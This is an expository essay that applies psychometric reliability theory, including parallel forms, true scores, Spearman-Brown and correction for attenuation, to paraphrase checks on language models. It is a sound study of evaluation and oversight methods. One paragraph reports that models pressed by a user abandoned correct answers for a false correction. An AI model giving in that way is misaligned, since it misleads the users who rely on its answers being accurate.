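# Parallel-forms reliability in psychometrics as a model for paraphrase checks on AI systems

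## Test forms, paraphrase checks and the comparison between them

In a paraphrase check, an evaluator asks an AI model the same question in several wordings and compares the answers. Psychometrics, the theory of mental testing, has a similar but older procedure in which examiners give people two or more interchangeable versions of a test and compare the scores. Psychometricians treat agreement between the versions as evidence of reliability, meaning that the scores are repeatable. Validity is the separate question of whether the scores mean what their users take them to mean.

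Suppose a user wants to know which EP (a record longer than a single and shorter than an album) the Spanish singer Rosalía released in 2019. The question comes from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions for testing language models. The user puts it to a model in five ways:

- What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?
- Name the EP that Rosalía released in 2019.
- In 2019 Rosalía put out an EP. What was it called?
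- What is the title of Rosalía's 2019 EP?
- Which EP by Rosalía came out in 2019?

All five times the model returns the same title.

The user has no answer key and would like to conclude that the title is correct. The five answers directly support a weaker claim, that the answer does not depend on which of these five wordings the user chooses. To conclude that the title is correct, the user also has to assume that a model lacking the fact will tend to answer differently when the wording changes. This assumption is somewhat plausible, because if such a model picked independently each time among ten equally likely titles, all five answers would match only once in 10,000 trials. But that figure depends on the picks being independent, and a model that has learned a wrong title from its training data may repeat it each time.

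Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, liken this kind of test to cross-examination, where a witness gains credibility by giving the same account under repeated questioning. Their method puts a neutral sentence in front of the question and leaves the question itself unchanged. For the Rosalía question, the added sentence is a remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They treat paraphrasing as an existing alternative, but note that a rewording can change what the question means. Both methods are practical because the user needs neither an answer key nor access to the model's internal probabilities, and does not have to rely on the model's own report of its confidence.

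These features matter most to people who must supervise models on questions they cannot grade themselves, a problem called scalable oversight. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes that such supervisors look for answers that cannot all be right. One example tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning, so a rotated board is the chess counterpart of a reworded question. If the engine evaluates the two boards differently, even a novice can tell that at least one evaluation is wrong, without knowing which is correct. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared the engine's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of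 the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

Matching answers to the same question do not prove that the answers are correct, although conflicting answers prove that at least one is wrong. Fluri and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to find incorrect answers, which complements methods that try to extract correct ones. The user with five matching titles is trying to infer from the match that the title is correct.

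### Score, error, reliability and validity

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high to distinguish reliability from accuracy. If someone dips this thermometer three times into a bath of exactly 37 degrees, it might read 39.1, 38.9 and 39.0. Each reading is an observed score. The small scatter around 39 is random error, which pushes readings up about as much as down and averages out in the long run. The true score is the average that endless independent repetitions would give, here 39.0.

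The name is misleading, because the true score is not the true temperature. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define true score as the expected value of observed scores over repetitions of a measurement procedure, and they note that this definition rules out interpreting it as the real amount of what is being measured. The bath is at 37 degrees, and the thermometer's true score for it is 39. The two-degree difference is systematic error. It recurs in every reading, so averaging doesn't remove it, and it becomes part of the true score.

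Assessing a thermometer's reliability requires more than one bath. If we measure twenty baths at different temperatures, the readings vary mostly because the baths differ and a little because of random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that is due to true scores, and for this thermometer it is close to 1. Adding two degrees to every reading leaves that share unchanged. The baths are the objects of measurement, the things whose differences the readings should show; in most tests, these are people.

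The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity therefore applies to the interpretation of a thermometer's readings rather than to the thermometer itself. The faulty thermometer gives good support for the interpretation "this bath is warmer than that one", but the interpretation "this bath is at 39 degrees" is false. For a model's factual answer, the relevant interpretation is that the answer is true.

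The division between true score and random error depends on what counts as a repetition, and Lee and Harris stress that no single definition is correct for every purpose. If a repetition means dipping the same thermometer again, its two-degree fault is part of the true score. If it means using a thermometer from another maker, with its own fault, the differences between makers become random error and the true score changes too. Someone testing a language model faces the same choice. They can measure repeat-sampling agreement by running an identical prompt several times with random sampling, or paraphrase stability by changing the wording. A model could have high repeat-sampling agreement but low paraphrase stability.

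In mental testing, the usual way to vary the questions is to write a second form of the test, built to the same plan. Traub and Rowley (1991) describe a case in which 199 eighth-grade students took two multiple-choice mathematics tests that covered the same achievements and were supposed to be equally difficult. Many students, perhaps most, got similar scores on both tests, but a few improved dramatically from one to the other. Forms that are meant to be interchangeable are called alternate forms. They are parallel forms only if each test taker's true score is the same on every form and the errors have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

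The two mathematics tests contained different problems, whereas a paraphrase check keeps the problem and changes its wording. Psychometrics covers this case too. According to the APA's *Standards*, users of survey instruments and some personality measures expect the same questions every time the test is given, and any substantial change in wording makes a different test form.

### The steps of a paraphrase check

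A paraphrase check begins with writing the rewordings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, a large paraphrase study of 13 models, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini for this step. Their instructions gave the model either a structural hint, such as reordering the clauses or substituting a safe synonym, or a tone, such as formal or casual. They discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because very small changes test very little.

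The next step is to screen the rewordings for meaning. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) requires paraphrases to have the same truth conditions and to introduce no new sub-questions. "What did Rosalía release in 2019?" fails because a single would also answer it. "What was Rosalía's first EP, and when did it come out?" breaks both requirements. Faghih and colleagues used two automatic filters. A judge model decided whether the two questions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model checked that each question implied the other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. When a bad paraphrase gets through the filters, a different answer may be correct because the question has changed.

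Each wording then goes to the model in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with no earlier turns. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, show how much earlier turns can matter. They pressed models into accepting a false correction to a right answer, then asked the original question again. With the whole conversation in context, the small model Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases. When the history held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it answered correctly in 42. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the model. Starting a fresh context takes little effort, so it is a sensible precaution with any model.

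Faghih and colleagues switched off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording. Even then, Lin (2026) points out in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, rounding in the hardware and unannounced model updates can still change the output for an identical prompt. A tester who wants to attribute a changed answer to the wording should therefore also rerun each wording a few times.

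The next step is to match the answers, which is hard because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "0.25" and "1/4", or a title with and without its subtitle. The checker also has to decide how to treat "I don't know". Wu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers were equivalent. Faghih and colleagues instead graded every answer to their factual questions against a reference as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared the grades. A user without an answer key has to compare the answers with one another, which can give a different result. If a model names a different wrong title under each wording, both answers get the same grade even though they differ.

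The last step is to compute agreement. The simplest measure is whether all the answers match. Another is the share of wordings that produce the most common answer. A third is the chance that two wordings drawn at random, with replacement, produce different answers. If four of the five Rosalía prompts give one title and the fifth gives another, the share is 0.8 and the chance of a mismatch is 0.32. If all five give the same title, the share is 1 and the chance of a mismatch is 0.

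Models fail such checks often enough that passing one is somewhat informative. On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 received at least two different grades within 29.7% of its sets of paraphrases. Its overall accuracy was nearly the same whether scored on the original wordings (38.3%) or by the most frequent grade in each set (38.4%), because gains on some questions offset losses on others. All wrong answers receive the same grade, so the answers must have differed at least as often as the grades did.

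### The comparison in the literature

Treating AI systems as test takers is an established practice. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and traces its beginnings to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), an article in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, applies the idea of test forms to prompt wordings. It defines parallel-forms reliability for language models as "consistency of scores across semantically equivalent prompt versions designed to measure the same construct". A construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly equates sensitivity to prompt format with the test-format effect in education, where the same knowledge earns different scores on different instruments.

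Lin is mostly concerned with personality, moral judgment and similar topics, and with researchers who give human questionnaires to models. One example in the review is a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. This notion of a form is wider than a paraphrase check requires, since it includes option labels and punctuation as well as phrasing. The definition still covers the five Rosalía prompts if we treat an answer as a score and a fact as a construct.

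The table below sets out the pairings that the comparison relies on.

| Mental testing | Paraphrase check | Does the pairing hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Test form | One wording of the question | Doubtful: a form usually has many items, a wording is one item rephrased |
| Test taker | Model | Doubtful: a reliability study compares many test takers, a user often has one model |
| Separate sittings | Fresh contexts | Largely holds |
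| Score | Answer | Doubtful: a score is a number, an answer is a piece of text that nobody has marked |
| Random error | Change of answer with the wording | Doubtful: the same error can recur under every wording |
| Criterion (an outside standard) | Answer key | Holds where a key exists |

Models are easier to test than people in only one part of the comparison, the pairing of test sittings with model contexts. A classical reliability coefficient assumes, as the APA's *Standards* put it, that taking one form has no effect on performance on the other. People can violate this assumption because they remember the first form and get tired. A model in a new conversation has no access to the previous one, unless the product includes a memory feature. Within a single conversation the assumption fails badly, because the model's earlier answers become part of the text it uses to generate the next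 one. Lin describes the result as a pressure toward conversational coherence, so five matching answers in one chat may be just one answer repeated four times.

Treating a model's answer as the counterpart of a test score is more troublesome. In Traub and Rowley's mathematics tests, each student's score came from marked responses, so agreement between the two forms was about how well the student had done. Nobody has marked the five Rosalía answers, so their agreement shows only that they match one another. The user with the five matching titles also wants that agreement to settle the interpretation, whereas Lin asks for stability across wordings before anyone interprets a model's responses, and adds that stability alone would not be enough.

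## How two forms of a test yield a reliability coefficient

The definition of reliability depends on true scores, which nobody can observe, because no examiner can test the same person endlessly without that person learning, remembering or getting tired. A single round of testing yields only the variance of the observed scores. Traub and Rowley show in *Understanding Reliability* that the examiner cannot tell from those scores how much of the variance comes from true scores and how much from error. An observed variance of 100 might consist of 90 from true scores and 10 from error, or of 40 from true scores and 60 from error. The differences between students would mostly recur at another sitting in the first case, but many of them would not in the second.

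Testers can estimate reliability by giving everyone two forms of the test. A student with a high true score should do well on both forms, but a lucky guess on one form should not help on the other. How closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together is therefore evidence about the true scores. If the forms are parallel, the correlation between them equals the reliability.

### From X = T + E to a correlation

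Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of test scores, starts from the equation

X = T + E

where X is a person's observed score, T the true score and E the error. Brennan (2021), in *Measurement Models*, calls the equation deceptively simple, because both terms on the right are unobservable and the model is useless without further definitions. The main one is that T is the average of X over repetitions. It follows that a person's errors average zero, whether T is high or low, and that errors are uncorrelated with true scores across a group of people. The variances then add up:

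Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. Early proofs assumed that true scores and errors are uncorrelated. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits Louis Guttman with showing in 1945 that true-score variance and error variance add up to observed-score variance without this assumption, if error is defined as variation over repeated trials. Novick (1965), in *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory*, followed Guttman's approach and derived the axioms from a rule for sampling scores.

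Suppose a group takes two forms of a test, with scores X₁ = T₁ + E₁ and X₂ = T₂ + E₂. The forms are parallel if each person has the same true score on both (T₁ = T₂ = T), the error variances are equal (Var(E₁) = Var(E₂)), and the errors are uncorrelated (Cov(E₁, E₂) = 0).

The derivation works with the covariance of the two sets of scores. To calculate it, the examiner takes each person's distance from the mean on form 1, multiplies it by the same person's distance from the mean on form 2, and averages the products. *Reliability and Classical Test Theory*, a set of university course slides, expands the covariance into four terms:

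Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(T₁, T₂) + Cov(T₁, E₂) + Cov(E₁, T₂) + Cov(E₁, E₂)

Because the true scores are equal, Cov(T₁, T₂) is the covariance of T with itself, which is Var(T). Equal true scores also remove the two middle terms, since T₁ is the same as T₂ and the errors on a form are uncorrelated with the true scores on that form. The condition of uncorrelated errors removes Cov(E₁, E₂). This leaves

Cov(X₁, X₂) = Var(T)

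Anyone can calculate the left side from two columns of scores, and the right side is the quantity that nobody could observe.

The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A standard deviation is the square root of a variance. Equal true scores and equal error variances together give both forms the same observed variance, Var(X), so the product of the standard deviations is also Var(X). Therefore

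Corr(X₁, X₂) = Var(T)/Var(X) = reliability

The correlation between parallel forms is already the reliability coefficient, so it doesn't need to be squared. In an example from Traub and Rowley's self-test, parallel forms that correlate 0.9 have a reliability of 0.9, not 0.81. Readers who know some statistics may want to square the correlation because a squared correlation usually gives a share of variance. Squaring the correlation between observed scores and true scores does give the reliability.

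For a worked example, let the true scores have a variance of 80 and the errors on each form a variance of 20. The observed variance is 100, the reliability is 80/100 = 0.80, and the two forms will correlate 0.80. The standard deviation of the errors is √20, or about 4.5 points. Psychometricians call this the standard error of measurement. An examiner who cannot see the errors can still calculate it from the observed standard deviation, here 10 points:

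Standard error of measurement = SD(X) × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.20 ≈ 4.5

If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of a person's scores will fall within 4.5 points of the true score. The difference between a person's scores on the two forms varies more than that, because both scores contain error. The variance of the difference is 20 + 20 = 40, so its standard deviation is about 6.3 points.

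When the group changes, the reliability can change even if the standard error stays the same. Suppose the same forms go to a more uniform class, whose true scores have a variance of only 20. The errors are as large as before, so the standard error is still 4.5 points, but the reliability drops to 20/40 = 0.50. Traub and Rowley describe an instructor whose teaching improves every year until most students score near the top of the scale. The reliability coefficient falls each year, although the test is unchanged and the students know more. For the same reason, Lewis, in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, warns against combining a reliability from one population with the standard deviation of another.

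### Two mathematics tests

The eighth graders took Traub and Rowley's two 30-item mathematics tests on different occasions. Among the larger changes, one student's score rose from 5 to 16 and another's dropped from 27 to 16. If we treat the tests as parallel forms, the correlation between their scores gives a reliability estimate of 0.63, so about 63% of the variance in scores came from true scores and 37% from error. The same students took two vocabulary tests, for which the estimate was 0.86.

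On average, the students scored about two points higher on one vocabulary test than on the other, so the tests were not equally difficult. Like the thermometer's two-degree fault, this difference does not affect the coefficient, because a correlation depends only on how far each student's score on a test is from that test's average.

Traub and Rowley would not say for certain that the mathematics tests were parallel, and they regard any correlation between alternate forms as an approximation to the reliability. The approximation improves as the forms match more closely. They suggest writing items in pairs, with both items in a pair testing the same skill at the same difficulty. Truman Kelley, an early test theorist, gave similar advice in 1923, which Traub quotes in full. Kelley wanted test takers to have enough practice beforehand that familiarity would not raise their scores on the second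 form. He also wanted items matched pair by pair in difficulty and type, but worded differently enough that people would not carry their errors over from one form to the other by remembering it.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

The reliability coefficient began as part of a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Random error in two measures makes the correlation between them smaller than the correlation between the underlying traits. Spearman corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate 0.40, the corrected correlation is 0.50.

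The correction was controversial. The statistician Karl Pearson had found that brothers correlate about 0.5 in mental characteristics, much as they do in physical ones. Spearman applied his formula and put the figure for mental ability at 0.8. According to Traub, Pearson replied that the formula was clearly wrong, since it could produce correlations above 1, and asked for an algebraic proof. Spearman published one in 1907 and later attributed the impossible values to sampling error.

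To use the correction, Spearman needed two independent measurements of each trait, and researchers often had only one test. In 1910 Spearman and William Brown published a solution in adjacent articles in the *British Journal of Psychology*. A researcher can score two halves of one test separately and correlate the scores as if the halves were two short forms. This correlation gives the reliability of a test half as long as the real one. Both articles included a formula for converting it to the reliability of the full test, and Traub considers Brown's proof the more elegant.

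The formula follows from adding two parallel forms together. Each person's true score on the combined test is 2T, and doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so the true-score variance is 4Var(T). The errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 2Var(E). In the worked example, the combined test has a true-score variance of 4 × 80 = 320 and an error variance of 2 × 20 = 40, so its reliability is 320/360, or 0.89.

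To get the general formula, write r for the reliability of one form. The reliability of the doubled test is

4Var(T) / (4Var(T) + 2Var(E)) = 2Var(T) / (2Var(T) + Var(E))

The denominator on the right equals Var(X) + Var(T), because Var(T) + Var(E) is Var(X). Dividing the top and bottom by Var(X) gives

Reliability of the doubled test = 2r / (1 + r)

With r = 0.80, the reliability of a test twice as long, 2r / (1 + r), is 1.6/1.8, again about 0.89. The same argument gives nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) for a test n times as long.

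For the mathematics tests, the formula predicts that a 60-item version would have a reliability of 0.77 instead of 0.63. Traub and Rowley give the example of a teacher whose 30-item test has a reliability of 0.72. Doubling the test to 60 items raises this to about 0.84, and doubling it again to 120 raises it to about 0.91, so the last 60 items add less than the 30 before them. Traub and Rowley call the prediction for 120 items exceedingly risky. The formula assumes that the added items work like the existing ones and that students approach them in the same way, which is unlikely once students are tired or bored. It also assumes uncorrelated errors, because an error that recurred in full on every form would grow as fast as the true scores.

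### Forms that are not quite parallel

Parallel forms are hard to write, so psychometricians have defined several weaker kinds of equivalence. Two forms are tau-equivalent (after the Greek letter for the true score) if everyone has the same true score on both, even if the error variances differ. Suppose again that the true scores have a variance of 80, and let the error variance be 20 on form 1 and 80 on form 2. The observed variances are then 100 and 160, and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.50. The covariance is still 80, because that part of the derivation did not assume equal error variances. The correlation, however, is 80/√(100 × 160), or about 0.63, which is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities and so lies between them. Lewis shows that the examiner can still recover both reliabilities by dividing the covariance by the variance of each form, which gives 80/100 for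 form 1 and 80/160 for form 2.

If everyone's true score is higher on one form by the same constant, the forms are essentially tau-equivalent, as the two vocabulary tests may be. The constant doesn't affect the covariance or the correlation, so the same method works.

Congeneric forms measure the same thing on different scales, so that T₂ = a + bT₁, with a and b constant. Suppose true scores on form 2 are half those on form 1, and both forms have an error variance of 20. Form 1 has a true-score variance of 80 and a reliability of 0.80, while form 2 has a true-score variance of 20 and a reliability of 0.50. The correlation between the forms is again about 0.63, but the method for tau-equivalent forms now gives the wrong reliabilities. Dividing the covariance of 40 by the observed variances of 100 and 40 gives 0.40 for form 1 and 1.00 for form 2. A correlation of 0.63, such as Traub and Rowley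 found in mathematics, could therefore come from two mediocre forms or from a good one and a poor one.

Some forms are not even congeneric because their true scores rank people differently, which lowers the correlation between the forms further. If both forms have a reliability of 0.80 and their true scores correlate 0.90, the observed correlation will be 0.72. An examiner who treats the forms as parallel will attribute the whole shortfall to random error, although part of it comes from the forms measuring somewhat different things.

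With only two forms, the examiner can hardly check which of these cases applies. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, counts three known quantities (two variances and a covariance) and ten unknown ones (the variances of the two true scores and two errors, and the six covariances among them). Assuming that the forms are parallel makes the problem solvable but leaves no information to test that assumption. With four forms, the examiner has enough data to test whether they are congeneric.

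Melià (2000), in *La cuestión de las mediciones paralelas*, argues that using more forms would not settle whether they are parallel. A statistical test can compare the means, variances and correlations of three or more forms. Forms that differ on these are not parallel, but forms that match may still not meet the definition, because equal means and variances do not guarantee that each person has the same true score on every form. Melià adds that a high correlation is not evidence of parallelism either. The standard formal treatment of the theory is *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (Lord and Novick, 1968). According to Melià, Lord and Novick thought a psychologist was unlikely ever to find three measurements that met the observable conditions.

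If the errors are uncorrelated and the forms are at least congeneric, the correlation between two forms lies between their reliabilities, so forms of similar quality will give a figure close to both. Melià's conclusion that the classical basis for estimating reliability remains speculative therefore seems too pessimistic for carefully built forms. For the same reason, unequal error variances are a fairly mild problem. Correlated errors and different true scores are more serious, and an examiner with only two forms can't rule them out from the scores.

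Another approach treats each form as a random sample of items from a large pool, without requiring the forms to match exactly. A vocabulary test might sample words from an unabridged dictionary, which can contain more than 500,000. Luck in the choice of words is then one source of error. *Educational Measurement* (2026) quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach recalling that psychometricians began to write generally about sampling items as well as people only after Frederic Lord formulated this idea in 1955. Cronbach and others later developed it into generalizability theory.

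### What each coefficient counts as error

The eighth graders took two forms of the mathematics test on different occasions, so their scores could have changed for several reasons. A student might have met a familiar type of problem on only one form, learned something between the tests, or guessed well once. The 37% error variance includes all these effects. If the students had taken both forms in one sitting, or the same form twice, some of these effects would have been absent and the coefficient would probably have been higher.

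Cronbach (1947), in *Test "Reliability"*, pointed out that researchers were using "reliability" for at least four different coefficients and treating one as an estimate of another. To separate them, he divided the variance in test scores by source. In a psychology exam, for example, some variance comes from abilities that help with many items, such as general knowledge of psychology or reading skill, and some comes from knowledge that only one item requires. Any of these can change between sittings. The remaining variance comes from guessing and brief lapses of attention. All four coefficients treat this remainder as error, but they differ in how they treat the other sources.

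| Coefficient | How to obtain it | Change in the test taker between sittings | Knowledge that only one item calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Same form, two sittings | Error | Part of the true score |
| Equivalence | Two forms, or two halves of one form, in one sitting | Does not arise | Error |
| Stability and equivalence | Two forms, two sittings | Error | Error |
| Self-correlation | Same form twice at the same instant (hypothetical) | Does not arise | Part of the true score |

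The mathematics result of 0.63 is a coefficient of stability and equivalence. This is usually the lowest of Cronbach's four coefficients, because it counts the most variation as error, and the self-correlation is the highest. Cronbach did not consider any one of them the right one. Someone who wants to predict performance next year needs a coefficient that includes stability, but someone studying a passing state does not.

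The coefficients can differ widely for measures of mood. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* reports four mood scales with an average internal consistency of 0.84, so the items within each scale agreed well at any one time. Their average stability over 30 minutes was only 0.50. The scales may still have measured mood quite precisely, since moods do change in half an hour. Ability is more stable, and the same chapter cites a study in which scores on an ability test correlated 0.66 with scores 66 years later.

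In a test-retest study, people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, right or wrong, which makes the scores look more stable than they are. They may also look up the answers between sessions, which changes their true scores. Alternate forms reduce both problems but require writing a second test.

Internal consistency requires only one form and one sitting. Its best-known measure, coefficient alpha, treats each item as a short form of the test. If all items have the same variance, alpha is the Spearman-Brown formula applied to the average correlation between items. Six items with an average correlation of 0.3 give (6 × 0.3)/(1 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.72. Lewis proves that, when errors are uncorrelated, alpha equals the reliability of the whole test if the items are essentially tau-equivalent and underestimates it otherwise. Alpha does not show that the items measure a single thing. The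 textbook chapter constructs a test from two unrelated sets of three items, with correlations of 0.75 within each set and zero between them. The average correlation is again 0.3, so alpha is again 0.72.

Cronbach called the self-correlation hypothetical because nobody can give a person the same test twice at the same instant. Repeat-sampling agreement in a language model comes close to it, provided that each run has a fresh context and the model stays fixed. A paraphrase check looks more like the coefficient of equivalence, since the wording changes and the model does not. However, two ordinary forms contain different items, so knowledge needed for only one item counts as error. Cronbach noted that this is less true when test writers match the forms so closely that paired items ask for the same piece of information, and paraphrases are the extreme case of such matching. All five Rosalía prompts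 ask for the same title, so a wrong title that the model has learned can become part of the true score.

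## Why a reliable measure can be invalid

The derivation of the reliability coefficient works for any true score, whether or not that score reflects what the test is supposed to measure. Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* illustrates this with a nonsense test. Its three items ask people whether they would like to be a military leader, what the value of an arithmetic expression is, and whether they are over six feet tall. The examiner multiplies the sum of the item scores by the number of letters in the person's name. The result means nothing, but Borsboom expects it to be highly reliable, because people's totals differ a lot and random error is small by comparison.

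### Repeated error inside the true score

A serious test can have a milder version of the same fault. Suppose a mathematics test consists of long word problems, so that weak readers lose marks on every form regardless of their mathematical skill. Each student's score is then

X = A + S + E

where A is the contribution of mathematical skill (the target), S is the contribution of reading (stable but irrelevant) and E is random error. Let the three be uncorrelated, with variances of 30, 50 and 20. The observed variance is 100.

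Reading affects a student's score the same way at every repetition, so the true score is A + S. Its variance is 80, and two parallel forms of the test will correlate at 0.80. This falls within the 0.70 to 0.90 that Lin gives as the usual benchmarks for established human instruments.

The correlation with mathematical skill is much lower. Because A is uncorrelated with S and E, the covariance of X with A is just the variance of A, which gives

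Corr(X, A) = 30 / (√100 × √30) ≈ 0.55

The square of 0.55 is 0.30, the share of the variance that comes from mathematical skill. If the contributions of reading and mathematics were swapped, the correlation with mathematical skill would be 0.71, and if reading supplied all 80 points, it would be zero. The two forms would correlate at 0.80 in every case, so an examiner with only the scores from the two forms could not tell these cases apart.

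More testing helps very little. Averaging five parallel forms cuts the variance of the random error from 20 to 4 and raises the reliability to 80/84, or 0.95. But the correlation with mathematical skill rises only from 0.55 to 0.60, and no number of forms would raise it above 0.61. Adding paraphrases to a paraphrase check has a similar limit, because it averages out errors that vary with the wording but leaves those that recur under every wording.

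Lin attributes some recurring error in language models to training text that overrepresents majority viewpoints and stereotypes, which shifts a model's responses in a consistent direction. A model that reliably scores as risk-averse may therefore be reproducing the average of its training text rather than showing a disposition of its own.

For yes-or-no facts, even random error can make the true score differ from the truth. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* describes students who flip a coin before reporting their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. No single report is right, but the average of many approaches the real age because the errors cancel. Errors can't cancel when someone sorts young chicks by sex, because the only possible mistake about a male is to call it female.

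Borsboom gives the example of a test for Alzheimer's disease that detects 80% of the patients who have it and clears 70% of those who don't, with all mistakes due to chance. If a positive result counts as 1 and a negative result as 0, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.80 and a patient without it has a true score of 0.30, although the correct values are 1 and 0. In the same way, a model that names the right EP in 80% of runs has a true score of 0.80 on that question if each correct answer counts as 1. In these cases the true score is on the correct side of 0.5, so repeating the test and taking the majority result would usually give the right answer, but this doesn't work when the model has learned a wrong title.

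### A shared offset and errors that differ from case to case

A stable error can be the same for every case or differ from case to case, and only errors that differ can lower a measure's correlation with the true values. The thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has the same error for every object. An infrared thermometer measures the heat coming off a surface, but shiny objects also reflect heat from their surroundings, so its error depends on the object. In the invented figures below, neither instrument has any random error.

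| Object | Actual temperature | Thermometer with a two-degree offset | Infrared thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| B | 30 | 32 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| D | 50 | 52 | 35 |
| Average error | | +2 | 0 |
| Reliability | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with actual temperature | | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Both instruments are perfectly reliable. The correlation with the actual temperature shows that the infrared thermometer is inaccurate, but it doesn't show the other instrument's offset. To find the offset, a tester has to compare the readings directly with the actual temperatures. Averaging the errors doesn't reveal the infrared thermometer's inaccuracy, because its large errors happen to cancel across the four objects.

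Numerical answers can have a constant offset, for example if a model dates every record one year too late, but titles cannot. Models usually get some factual questions right and others wrong. If a model always gives a wrong title for Rosalía's EP and always gives the right one for another singer's, its error is constant within each question but differs between questions, like the infrared thermometer's error. Comparing answers across wordings never reveals this mistake, but marking them against a key does.

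### The ceiling that reliability puts on validity

When testers have a criterion, they often express validity as a correlation between the test and the criterion, called a validity coefficient. Reliability limits how high this coefficient can be. Let Y be the criterion. Since X = T + E,

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, Y) + Cov(E, Y)

If random error on the test has nothing to do with the criterion, the last term is zero. Dividing by the standard deviations of X and Y turns the left side into the validity coefficient, and the right side can be rearranged to give

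Corr(X, Y) = Corr(T, Y) × SD(T)/SD(X) = Corr(T, Y) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so the validity coefficient cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. The limit depends on errors being uncorrelated, both in this derivation and in the estimate of reliability. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, add that a test reaches the limit only when the criterion is the test's own true score, and they expect most tests to fall far below it.

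For the test of word problems, the ceiling is √0.80, or 0.89. The true scores correlate 0.61 with mathematical skill because much of their variance comes from reading. Multiplying 0.61 by 0.89 gives the 0.55 found earlier.

Low reliability puts a low ceiling on the validity coefficient, so a test that correlates 0.60 with a criterion must have a reliability of at least 0.36. High reliability, however, allows the coefficient to be anything from zero up to the ceiling. A paraphrase check has the same asymmetry, since conflicting answers reveal an error but matching answers do not rule one out.

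Lin cites a common slogan, "No measure can be more valid than it is reliable", which is correct if both figures are shares of variance. Reliability is already a squared correlation, between observed scores and true scores, but a validity coefficient is not squared. In Lin's example, a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore have a validity coefficient as high as √0.40, or 0.63, which is 0.40 when squared. The slogan is also easy to misremember as meaning that reliable measures are valid, which doesn't follow whether or not the validity coefficient is squared.

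### Courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive

Data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934 show high reliability with little sign of validity. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) reprinted the results for the four most valid of the study's eight traits. The study measured each trait in two ways, through the judgments of fellow students and through a word-association test. If both methods measured honesty, children whose peers rated them as honest should also have scored high for honesty on the association test.

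The peer ratings had reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.89, but they correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with the association test. These correlations somewhat understate how closely the two measures are related, because the association test was itself unreliable. Spearman's correction for attenuation allows for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. That divisor is the ceiling on the correlation between two unreliable measures, and the result estimates how strongly the two sets of true scores correlate. The last two columns below apply these formulas to the published figures.

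| Trait | Reliability of peer ratings | Reliability of association test | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Poise | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| School drive | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

If the true scores had agreed perfectly, the observed correlations would have been around 0.5. The corrected correlations range from 0.18 to 0.28, so the true scores on the two measures share about 3% to 8% of their variance. Random error explains part of the poor agreement, but most of it must come from stable differences in what the two methods measure.

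Even these corrected figures may be too high. Johnson observes in *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation* that using two forms of a test that aren't equivalent tends to lower the reliability coefficient without lowering the test's correlations with other measures. The correction then divides by too small a number.

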